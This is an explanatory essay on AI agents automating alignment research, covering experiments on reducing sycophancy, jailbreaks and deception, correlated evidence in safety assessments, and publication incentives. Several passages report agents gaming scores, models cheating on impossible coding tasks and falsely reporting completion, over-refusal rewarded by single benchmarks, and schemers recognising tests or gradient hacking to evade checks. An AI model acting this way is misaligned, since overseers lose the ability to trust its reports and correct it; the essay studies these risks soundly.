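The studies so far have been about people, who have to give even a quick attempt some of their attention. Automated alignment researchers come closer to the extreme case, because another attempt costs only some computing time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose 1,601 ways of making models safer. (On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the same study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

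They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each failure they picked a small open model that had room to improve, and three to five public benchmarks that measured the problem. A run then went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods.
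2. Five other agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, started work in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of results, ranked a few ideas, and wrote up its favourite as a short paper before it had any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
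5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

Each agent then began again with its notes from earlier rounds, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. A method that does nothing on the third scores zero, so an agent couldn't get a high score by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

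Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and tested the leading methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. Finally, they ran audits with Petri, a tool in which another model talks to the trained one and invents situations that might bring out the bad behaviour.

In Chen and colleagues' chart of all ten runs, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But all ten of these methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed the check for lost abilities because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

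### Many versions of one idea

For each failure, the agents mostly stuck to one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the literature, where these approaches already dominated. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, however, the agents switched approach about halfway through, once another one did better.

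Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and measured how evenly recent proposals were spread across them. On a scale from 0 (all in one family) to 1 (the same number in each), the average stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly, while the agents' best score kept rising. They conclude that agents' breadth of exploration does not correlate with their performance.

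That comparison is weak evidence because the best score so far can never fall. It would rise while variety stayed flat, whether or not variety helped. The runs also reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when the search was slightly more varied, but that may be because the first improvements are usually the easiest to find.

A better test compared teams with different starting points on jailbreaks. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with a single idea shared by all five agents, and seven with five different ideas, one per agent. The teams with five ideas were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were working mostly within one family of methods. The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher, but the scores were too close to separate the three kinds.

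Within their chosen family of methods, the agents kept adding parts. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method, and its ratings rose during every run. More complex methods scored higher, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation between complexity and score shrank or reversed. These ratings give little reason to think the extra parts helped, even though a method with six interacting parts can look more developed than one with two.

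Chen and colleagues also tried to force originality by having a model reject any proposal it rated too predictable. On sycophancy, the resulting method beat the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, it only matched the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audit. Two runs can't settle whether originality helps, but in both, the benchmark scores were a poor guide to the audit results.

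### An experiment in which variety helped

An April 2026 experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a different result. It studied a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and makes some mistakes. The goal is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

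They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A method gets 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model matches a model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23 on a task that involves judging which of two chat replies is better. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

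Each of the nine agents had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Nine more agents started without directions and soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this group made much less progress, although its score was still almost triple the human score.

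*FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine learning research tasks, also offers some support for variety. Among agent systems using the same underlying model, those that explored more varied ideas tended to get better results.

The kind of problem may explain why variety helped here but not with jailbreaks. Researchers had already published good ways of reducing jailbreaks, and the agents had a survey of them from the start, so the agents had less to gain by looking elsewhere. Weak-to-strong supervision was an open problem, and the known methods did badly on it. If this is right, convergence does the most harm on the problems people understand least. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, and the August agents also used a newer model.

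Repeating a whole run may not add much variety either. Arcadia Impact's alignment team ran groups of four to six Claude agents on alignment tasks for about 16 hours at a time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and the same failures, so a large number of AI-produced papers may provide less independent evidence than it appears to. In one task, the agents had to find evidence that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. Although nobody had suggested it, agents in two separate runs, using different Claude models, calculated how much of a popular testing framework Claude had written and made this their main evidence.

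### What the attempts have to pass

A hundred and fifty quick attempts can amount to thorough work if the tests are good enough. Chen and colleagues showed how much the tests matter by removing some. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, with one benchmark instead of three. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one of the other two benchmarks and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

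They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams, each using a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the winners' scores on tests they hadn't seen barely changed on average. Using a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%.

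The weak-to-strong methods also worked less well outside their original setting. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then took a third method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's system for training its products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their way of getting judgements out of the larger model was too simple. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with. In all three projects, agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the work.

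Even with several benchmarks, long searches had diminishing returns. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard (lower scores are safer).

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In the audits, nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The audits covered so few methods that they could have missed slow gains above the middle, but on deception the top method did no better than the one in the middle.

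A researcher following Duede and colleagues' stopping rule might have moved on around there. The agents continued because the experiment gave them 48 hours and no other project. In a longer run, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, then submitted 112 more, none of which beat it. These agents didn't have to weigh continuing against other projects, so the people who set the time limit decided how far the work would go.

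### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage and beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%.

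The people had no chance to run a method, see where it failed and change it. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much for the result to count. Some of these ideas might have needed only a round of tuning.

The two best ideas for reducing deception, a human proposal and the agents' method, both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The human proposal's settings were meant as starting values, but its author never got to tune them. The agents' advantage may have come less from a better idea than from developing a similar one further, which is an advantage in depth.

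The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 that didn't. This suggests that they didn't need a person to choose their direction, but every run began with a survey of human research.

The comparison has another bias, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each human idea got one result, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Suppose all 150 methods truly close 40% of the gap, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score would then be about 53% on average, purely by luck. A researcher whose one idea truly closes 45% would probably lose, although her idea is better than all 150. On new test questions, the winning method would score only about 40%.

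Noise of that size couldn't explain a gap between 85% and 20%, but it could change the winner when results are close. It doesn't inflate the agents' audit results, because nobody used the audits to choose the winners.

### Four kinds of alignment work

Before the agents started, people had chosen the ten failures, inspected the benchmarks by hand and decided how to detect lost abilities. In March 2026, Africa forecast that AI would take over this kind of preparation much later than the work that follows it.

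| Category | Example | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended work within one area | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Depends on the area, and probably faster in machine learning than in theory |
| C. Making a vague concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles progress, with no step change within 18 months |
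| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner when the task is easy to specify clearly, its results are easy to check, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful and few fields are involved. Running a benchmark meets all these conditions, but deciding whether it measures the right concern meets almost none of them. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions in a minute, but somebody still has to judge which one matters. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying people to carry out experiments and instead support researchers who are good at choosing directions.

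In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although the same people often do both today. If AI automates the experiments first, working out what to measure becomes more urgent.

The August study fits this order. Its agents did category A work and some category B work, when they invented variations on known methods, but people had already done the category C work. Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence about category C, and one of Arcadia's runs suggests that the boundary may be less firm. Agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A second run went much the same way. People still set the goal, but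 the agents noticed that the measure was too easy and improved it.

### The pull towards problems with a score

If agents are much better at problems with benchmarks, researchers may choose more of those problems. Suppose a researcher can work on one of two problems. The first has good benchmarks, and she gets one result a month, worth 1 unit. The second has no benchmarks, so she gets a result only every two months, but each is worth 3 units. The second is the better choice because it yields 1.5 units a month. Agents then make work on the first problem five times faster and work on the second twice as fast. The first now yields 5 units a month and the second yields 3, so she switches, even though each result on the second is still worth three times as much.

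She could instead leave the first problem to the agents and work on the second herself. Wen and colleagues hope for this, arguing that well-specified problems take up time people could spend on vaguer, riskier ones. This division of work depends on the agents needing little supervision, and Arcadia's experience isn't encouraging. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions in increasingly obscure jargon. In one case, a researcher who knew the task well thought the run had gone better than it had.

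The pull is already visible in how Chen and colleagues selected their failures. They chose widely studied failures, and they used a benchmark only if it had at least 25 items to score and the small model did neither too well nor too badly on it. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude any failure that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing, and that these could become dangerous in stronger models. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes them hard to study in half-hour experiments.

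Having a score doesn't make a problem measurable. Arcadia's agents wrote a blog post about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers, and other language models graded it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

The shift in alignment agendas is so far a prediction, but it resembles what Hao and colleagues found in the natural sciences, where AI spread most in topics with plentiful data. One possible remedy is to make benchmarks easier to build. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would take a few examples of a newly discovered failure and build a realistic test for it. If the tool worked, agents could take on a new problem soon after it was discovered.

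### Thoroughness across a whole programme

The August work looks much deeper as one project to reduce sycophancy in a small model than as 221 separate projects, one for each method. Each method got only half an hour of training and a score, which looks shallow, but the run then tested the best on a hidden benchmark, in audits and on a larger model. A person short of time might have skipped all three checks.

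Because runs took little effort, Chen and colleagues could also investigate why the sycophancy methods worked, by repeating the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. When agents could use only plain supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, they closed no more than 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. Allowing one more training objective, which keeps the model close to its own answers from better conditions, raised this to 18.7%. Without restrictions, the agents closed 26.4%. The training objective therefore seems to have mattered much more than the data, at least for this failure and this model. Each restricted search involved at least 150 methods. Few people would do that by hand to explain a result they already had, so this is a clear case of AI speeding up discretionary development.

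Searches like these are only as thorough as the tests people prepare for them. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that this preparation should start immediately. Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a pipeline, a procedure people have already designed, from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas.

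One such pipeline would prepare a new model to monitor other AI systems. Before the model comes out, a safety team builds tests of whether it hides its abilities or would collude with the systems it monitors. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and puts the model to work immediately if it passes. Hobbhahn's main argument is that if a team could have used today's models to improve safety but didn't, the next generation will be less safe than it might have been. Some of the preparation, such as changing how a company works, will also take months however capable AI becomes.

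Hobbhahn considers evaluations, monitoring and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) good candidates for pipelines. Pipelines would help much less in fields such as scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, because progress there depends more on new ideas. In those fields, researchers can write down well-defined projects for later AI systems and work out how to judge the results. Hobbhahn doubted that the AI of the time could automate research itself, but the experiments of 2026 have made that doubt outdated for problems with good benchmarks.

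A pipeline should make routine checks more thorough, because it runs every check on every new model without anyone having to decide whether each one is worth the time. But it also favours work that people already know how to measure. One reader of Hobbhahn's post objected that if people automate the experiments but not the theory, AI systems may begin improving themselves before anyone has a framework that would still hold for superintelligence.

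In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith describes how automated researchers could use measurable work to help with the rest. They could run many experiments on the methods people will need for judging harder research, including scalable oversight and ways to detect models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic similarly hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that worked across many subjects could help train agents to evaluate tasks with no clear score. The one method that Wen and colleagues tried at production scale made no measurable difference, so that hope still lacks support. Bowkis and colleagues worry that on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

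## What many shallow results are worth as evidence of safety

Before a company deploys a new AI system, somebody has to judge how likely it is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call this judgement an overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of the probability that the system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal document, a collection of test results or one person's opinion. They want it to be calibrated, so that if assessors gave each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one would be scheming.

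No single experiment can currently provide that estimate, because each one measures only a proxy, so assessors have to combine many results. AI tools give them more results to combine, but many shallow studies together can be much weaker evidence than they appear.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people and AI agents assess the next generation of agents, which then helps to assess the generation after that. One mistaken assessment can therefore lead to others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

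### How an assessment goes wrong

A safety assessment can be wrong because a study in it is wrong, for example if a researcher misjudges what a result on small models implies about a large one. It can also be wrong when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the assessors will be overconfident if they treat a doubt that applies to all the studies as a separate doubt about each one.

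Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment it could come too late, because a company that trusts an optimistic assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

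People make such errors without any help from AI, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to spot. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, much as Kane's assistant put the answer to a supposedly blind review in a file name. If agents also design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. Eventually the agents' arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow.

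Some of this is already visible in developers' own tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes similar behaviour on real projects in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that AI work was improving in appearance faster than in quality. Asking another copy of the AI to review the work helped, but a misleading write-up could persuade the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had described the exact type of cheating to look for.

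In April 2026, Greenblatt thought this behaviour was about 70% likely to become much less of a problem within a year on similar tasks, but very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. Judging what can be inferred about alignment from a proxy is one of those tasks.

### When there is too much to review

More papers contain more errors, and hurried reviewers will miss a larger share of them. Suppose that one paper in five has a serious error and a reviewer has 40 hours. With ten papers, she spends four hours on each and catches 80% of the errors. With a hundred papers, she has 24 minutes for each and catches 30%. The number of errors she misses rises from 0.4 on average to 14, and the share of flawed papers among those she accepts rises from about 5% to 15%. These figures are invented, but review records from the software company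 He and colleagues studied show how quickly human attention to each piece of work can fall when output doubles.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more reassuring about the models of its time. People could still understand what those models did by looking at it directly, and needed AI help only because there was so much of it. If that is still true, a company could solve much of the problem by producing less research or hiring more reviewers.

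### What a hundred similar studies add up to

Even if reviewers caught every error in the individual papers, they would still have to combine the results. Suppose n studies each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users, and their errors are of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out in the average. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), less of the error cancels. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of one study's error. The same number of independent studies would bring it down to σ²/n, so the correlated studies are worth only

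n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Studies | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

If the correlation between studies (ρ) is 0.5, ten studies provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under 2. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, however many studies researchers add. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this problem for information sources in general and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

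The correlations in the table are illustrative, because the real ones between alignment studies are unknown. According to Bowkis and colleagues, they would arise because copies of an agent share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and concepts. The Arcadia reruns that converged on the same strategies suggest that correlations between automated studies could be high.

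A single value of ρ also leaves out connections that appear only among three or more studies. For example, three studies could each be wrong half the time, with no connection between the errors of any two, and still all be wrong together a quarter of the time. If the three were fully independent, that would happen only an eighth of the time.

### Ten thin studies or two tests of their assumption

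Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than the ten papers suggest.

An example with invented numbers can show how much higher. Suppose researchers put a model in situations where scheming would pay off, and every study assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is true, each study has a 50% chance of catching a schemer. If the assumption is false, a schemer recognises every test and behaves well. A model that isn't scheming always passes. Before the studies, the assessors think there is a 20% chance that the model is a schemer and a 10% chance that the assumption is false.

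| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that the model is a schemer |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ten studies, wrongly treated as independent | 0.06% |
| Ten studies | 2.5% |
| A hundred studies | 2.4% |
| Five studies and two tests of the assumption | 0.9% |

Assessors who treat the ten studies as independent assume that a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing each one, regardless of how it did on the others. They therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 40. Another ninety studies would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests.

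The last row replaces most of the studies with two that examine this possibility. One could ask the model to sort records of tests from records of real use, and the other could search its internals for signs that it recognises a test. In the calculation, each has an independent 80% chance of exposing a false assumption and never rejects a true one. If both support the assumption, seven studies give more reassurance than a hundred thin ones. The assessors learn that the other studies provide almost no evidence of safety if either refutes it.

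One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary thought they had overstated the danger of overconfidence. The reader argued that people will discount AI-generated research because they will know it contains hidden errors, so millions of AI-generated papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. In the reader's view, the main result would be a lot of wasted work, and assessors would change their beliefs little.

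Discounting each paper separately can't protect assessors from a flaw that all the papers share. In the example, a pass is twice as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from a schemer when the assumption holds. If cautious assessors count each pass as only 1.2 times as likely, they put the risk at 3.9% after ten studies, a little above the correct 2.5%. But if they keep treating the studies as independent, they put it below one in 300 million after a hundred. They also need to limit how far the whole collection can change their estimate, which requires knowing what the papers have in common.

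Another reader compared the problem with the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations between mortgages from a period when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, investments that had seemed separate failed together. The reader doubted that combining the evidence better would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the frame behind all of it.

### Plausible mistakes and sabotage

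The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that catastrophe is more likely to come from AI-assisted research that looks right but isn't than from scheming. Abram Demski finds this plausible and develops the idea in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). "Slop" is low-quality content that AI makes easy to mass-produce.

In Wentworth's story, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team uses the AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a solution that looks fine at first glance. The team has experience only with weaker systems, and it can't test the solution safely because that would mean building the superintelligence. The company adopts the solution and lets its AI improve itself. The solution doesn't work, and by the time anybody discovers this, if anybody does, it is too late.

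Part of Demski's evidence came from personal experience of asking models for new proofs. The models of the time gave circular arguments, and each new model's mistakes took longer to find. Mathematics is no longer a good example, because today's models are much stronger at it and a computer can check a formal proof. But no such check exists for a claim that a training method will still work on a superintelligence.

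A reader objected that AI that produces slop is AI that doesn't work well, so its ideas for improving itself should fail too and the catastrophe would never arrive. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model's immediate performance, and discard the changes that don't. Long-term effects are much harder to test, so the dangerous changes are those that seem to work. Demski had watched a developer call a new coding tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose nearly all enthusiasm over the next few hours. As tools improve, Demski expects such disappointments to take months or years to arrive.

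The same reader also thought that the type of failure hardly mattered. The reader argued that aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, so companies may build it before anyone knows how to align it, whether their AI gives a convincing wrong answer or says "I don't know". People can also persuade themselves, without any help from AI, that they have solved the problem. Demski accepted that this was a serious point. The argument about slop depends on companies behaving differently if the AI says "I don't know". A thin study that looks finished could do more harm than no study if a company would otherwise wait, but better research won't stop a company that would go ahead anyway.

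### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can evaluate automated research. They can examine the research itself (what Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation) or how it was produced (process-focused evaluation). With the second method, someone who can't follow string theory may still have good reason to trust a textbook on it if she knows that competent professors wrote it in good faith.

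A researcher usually has good evidence that her colleagues are trying to do sound work, and she may rely on it more than she realises. She has less evidence of this for an AI agent, but she could get more by testing the agent on problems whose answers people can check, then studying whether its good behaviour carries over to harder ones. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, similarly compares using AI researchers with hiring people, where one risk is hiring somebody whose work looks good only because you are bad at evaluating it.

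Process-focused evaluation would make it easier to assess many papers, because one careful judgement about an agent applies to all its papers. But those papers would then share another assumption, that the judgement is right. If it is wrong, they all lose their support.

How hopeful to be also depends on the type of research. Research that aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of working out whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, as in philosophy. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, so Carlsmith expects that part to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. Companies that want to automate those sciences will also have commercial reasons to develop better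 evaluation methods.

This comparison has a limit, according to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Revenue will eventually show whether AI has become more capable, but people must rely on their own judgement, which may be faulty, to tell whether it is aligned.

Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because it has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Carlsmith's optimism therefore applies more to the individual studies than to the overall assessment. Extra studies make that assessment harder, because any two might share an assumption, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten studies to 499,500 with a thousand.

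### Compressing a thousand studies into a few

An assessor with a thousand studies could ask an agent to pick out the most important ones, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose "compactification", in which an agent would occasionally carry out a few completely new studies designed to capture as much as possible of what the whole body of research had found.

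A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and the score would rise with the accuracy of its predictions. Suppose a thousand studies each answered a yes-or-no question, and half the answers were yes. An agent that had read nothing would get about 500 right by guessing. If it got 900 right after reading five new studies, those five would contain most of what the thousand had found. Developers could train agents on this score to make them better at compressing research.

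This would add depth at the end of a broad search. With only five studies, people could read each one properly, question its assumptions and ask for further checks, and they would have only ten pairs of studies to compare.

However, the score measures agreement with the original research, which may be wrong. If the thousand studies all wrongly assumed that the model couldn't recognise a test, five new studies with the same flaw could score very well. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the flaw in five studies than in a thousand, but they would still have to look for it. The predicting agent might also understand the new studies better than people do, especially if it were a copy of the agent that wrote them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest compactification for future research and report no tests of it.

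### When breadth helps

Breadth strengthens a safety assessment when the studies would fail for different reasons. By the formula above, ten studies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than twice as much as a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. To lower the correlation, researchers could combine tests of behaviour with methods that read a model's internals, or repeat a study with AI assistants from another developer. Running the same test on fifty more prompts makes one estimate more precise, but the estimate still relies on the same assumptions.

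It also helps to record those assumptions. One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary had built prototypes of a display that shows which projects share a dataset or an assumption, so that a reviewer who finds a fault in one can see what else it affects. None of the prototypes had yet proved more useful than the reader's normal way of working. Another reader, who tests physical AI systems, suggested listing the situations that matter and measuring how many the tests have covered. That would show gaps in an assessment, but not whether the tests reveal anything about alignment.

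Running many quick studies is more useful for finding danger than for establishing safety. If researchers run a hundred quick tests, each checking something different, and one seems to show the model deceiving its users, they can investigate that case thoroughly. A hundred passes are much weaker evidence of safety if the model could have recognised every test as a test.

Assessors can't assume that studies that were independent for one model will be independent for the next. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. Studies with quite different methods might all take for granted that no model can do this. If a new model learned how, their conclusions would fail together.

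## Which incentives reward depth and which reward volume

Whether a study gets the checks that a safety assessor needs depends partly on who benefits from them. The researcher who tested whether a model lies about its mistakes could spend an afternoon rerunning the test without a reward. If that check overturns her headline result, it benefits the field greatly, because others won't rely on the result, but it leaves her worse off, with less to publish.

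Most checks burden their author less than that, and testing five more models usually makes a paper look stronger. But researchers get much of their credit once a paper is publishable, even though the result may need much more work before the field can use it.

Duede and colleagues leave this gap out of their model because they assume that a researcher's gain from a project equals its scientific value. The gap can be added to the earlier example, in which faster discovery and required work lowered thoroughness from 83% to 68%. Suppose the researcher gets 30% of the possible credit once a project is publishable, and the other 70% in proportion to its thoroughness.

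| Tools and credit | Thoroughness | Projects a year | Value to the field a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools, credit matches value | 83% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Old tools, 30% of credit on publication | 73% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Faster tools, credit matches value | 68% | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Faster tools, 30% of credit on publication | 45% | 7.5 | 3.4 |

With the old tools, the field loses about 3% of the value it could have had because of the misplaced credit. With the faster tools it loses about 11%, because the researcher can collect the credit for publishing much more often. The field is still better off than before the faster tools arrived. If half the credit came on publication, she would do no discretionary development at all with the faster tools.

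Narayanan and Kapoor write in *Could AI slow science?* that universities judge people on papers and grant money because production is easier to measure than progress. This was tolerable when a paper took months of work, because the number of papers roughly reflected the effort behind them. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes an essay by the biologist Ran Blekhman, who argues that the paper "has come loose from the science" because anyone can now generate a plausible one without doing any research.

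### When universities count papers

The best evidence that counting papers affects how people use AI comes from a management journal, *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better* (2026), its editors Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues ran an AI detector on the abstracts of nearly 7,000 manuscripts. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years, and manuscripts with signs of AI writing accounted for the growth.

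To test whether incentives played a part, Gartenberg and colleagues used a ranking of business schools that began in 2005 and counts articles in 24 journals, including their own. Some schools published much more in those journals after the ranking appeared, which suggests that they had started to reward publishing there. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. They compared how many manuscripts each group submitted before and after ChatGPT came out.

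The schools that had responded to the ranking increased their submissions by about 0.1 manuscripts per school per month more than the others did, or a little over one a year. None of the difference came from manuscripts with little or no AI writing.

Counting papers seems to have produced more of them without necessarily making most of them worse. More than half of the extra manuscripts had an AI score between 15% and 30%. Editors invited revisions of 13.1% of manuscripts in that range, compared with 11.9% of those that scored below 15% and 3.2% of those above 70%. The test is rough, as Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge, because they had to infer each school's incentives from its publication record. When they left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank by a third and was only weakly significant.

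Editors took on much of the extra work. The journal went from six to eleven deputy editors, who screen new manuscripts, and from about 30 to about 60 active senior editors. All of them are volunteers, and a school that pays a bonus for each article doesn't pay for their time.

### Whether different rewards produce deeper work

Three studies that predate coding agents help show how much a researcher's circumstances matter. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. In the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people for five years at a time, let them change direction, and tended to forgive early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funded specified projects and was stricter about renewing them. The study tracked Howard Hughes scientists before and after their appointment and compared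 them with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. Appointment raised their output of papers by about 39%, and of papers in the top 1% by citations by about 96%. They also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before.

This suggests that patient funding encourages bolder work, though the institute may also have been good at choosing people who were about to do well. The result is weaker evidence about thoroughness, because a paper can attract many citations without being thorough.

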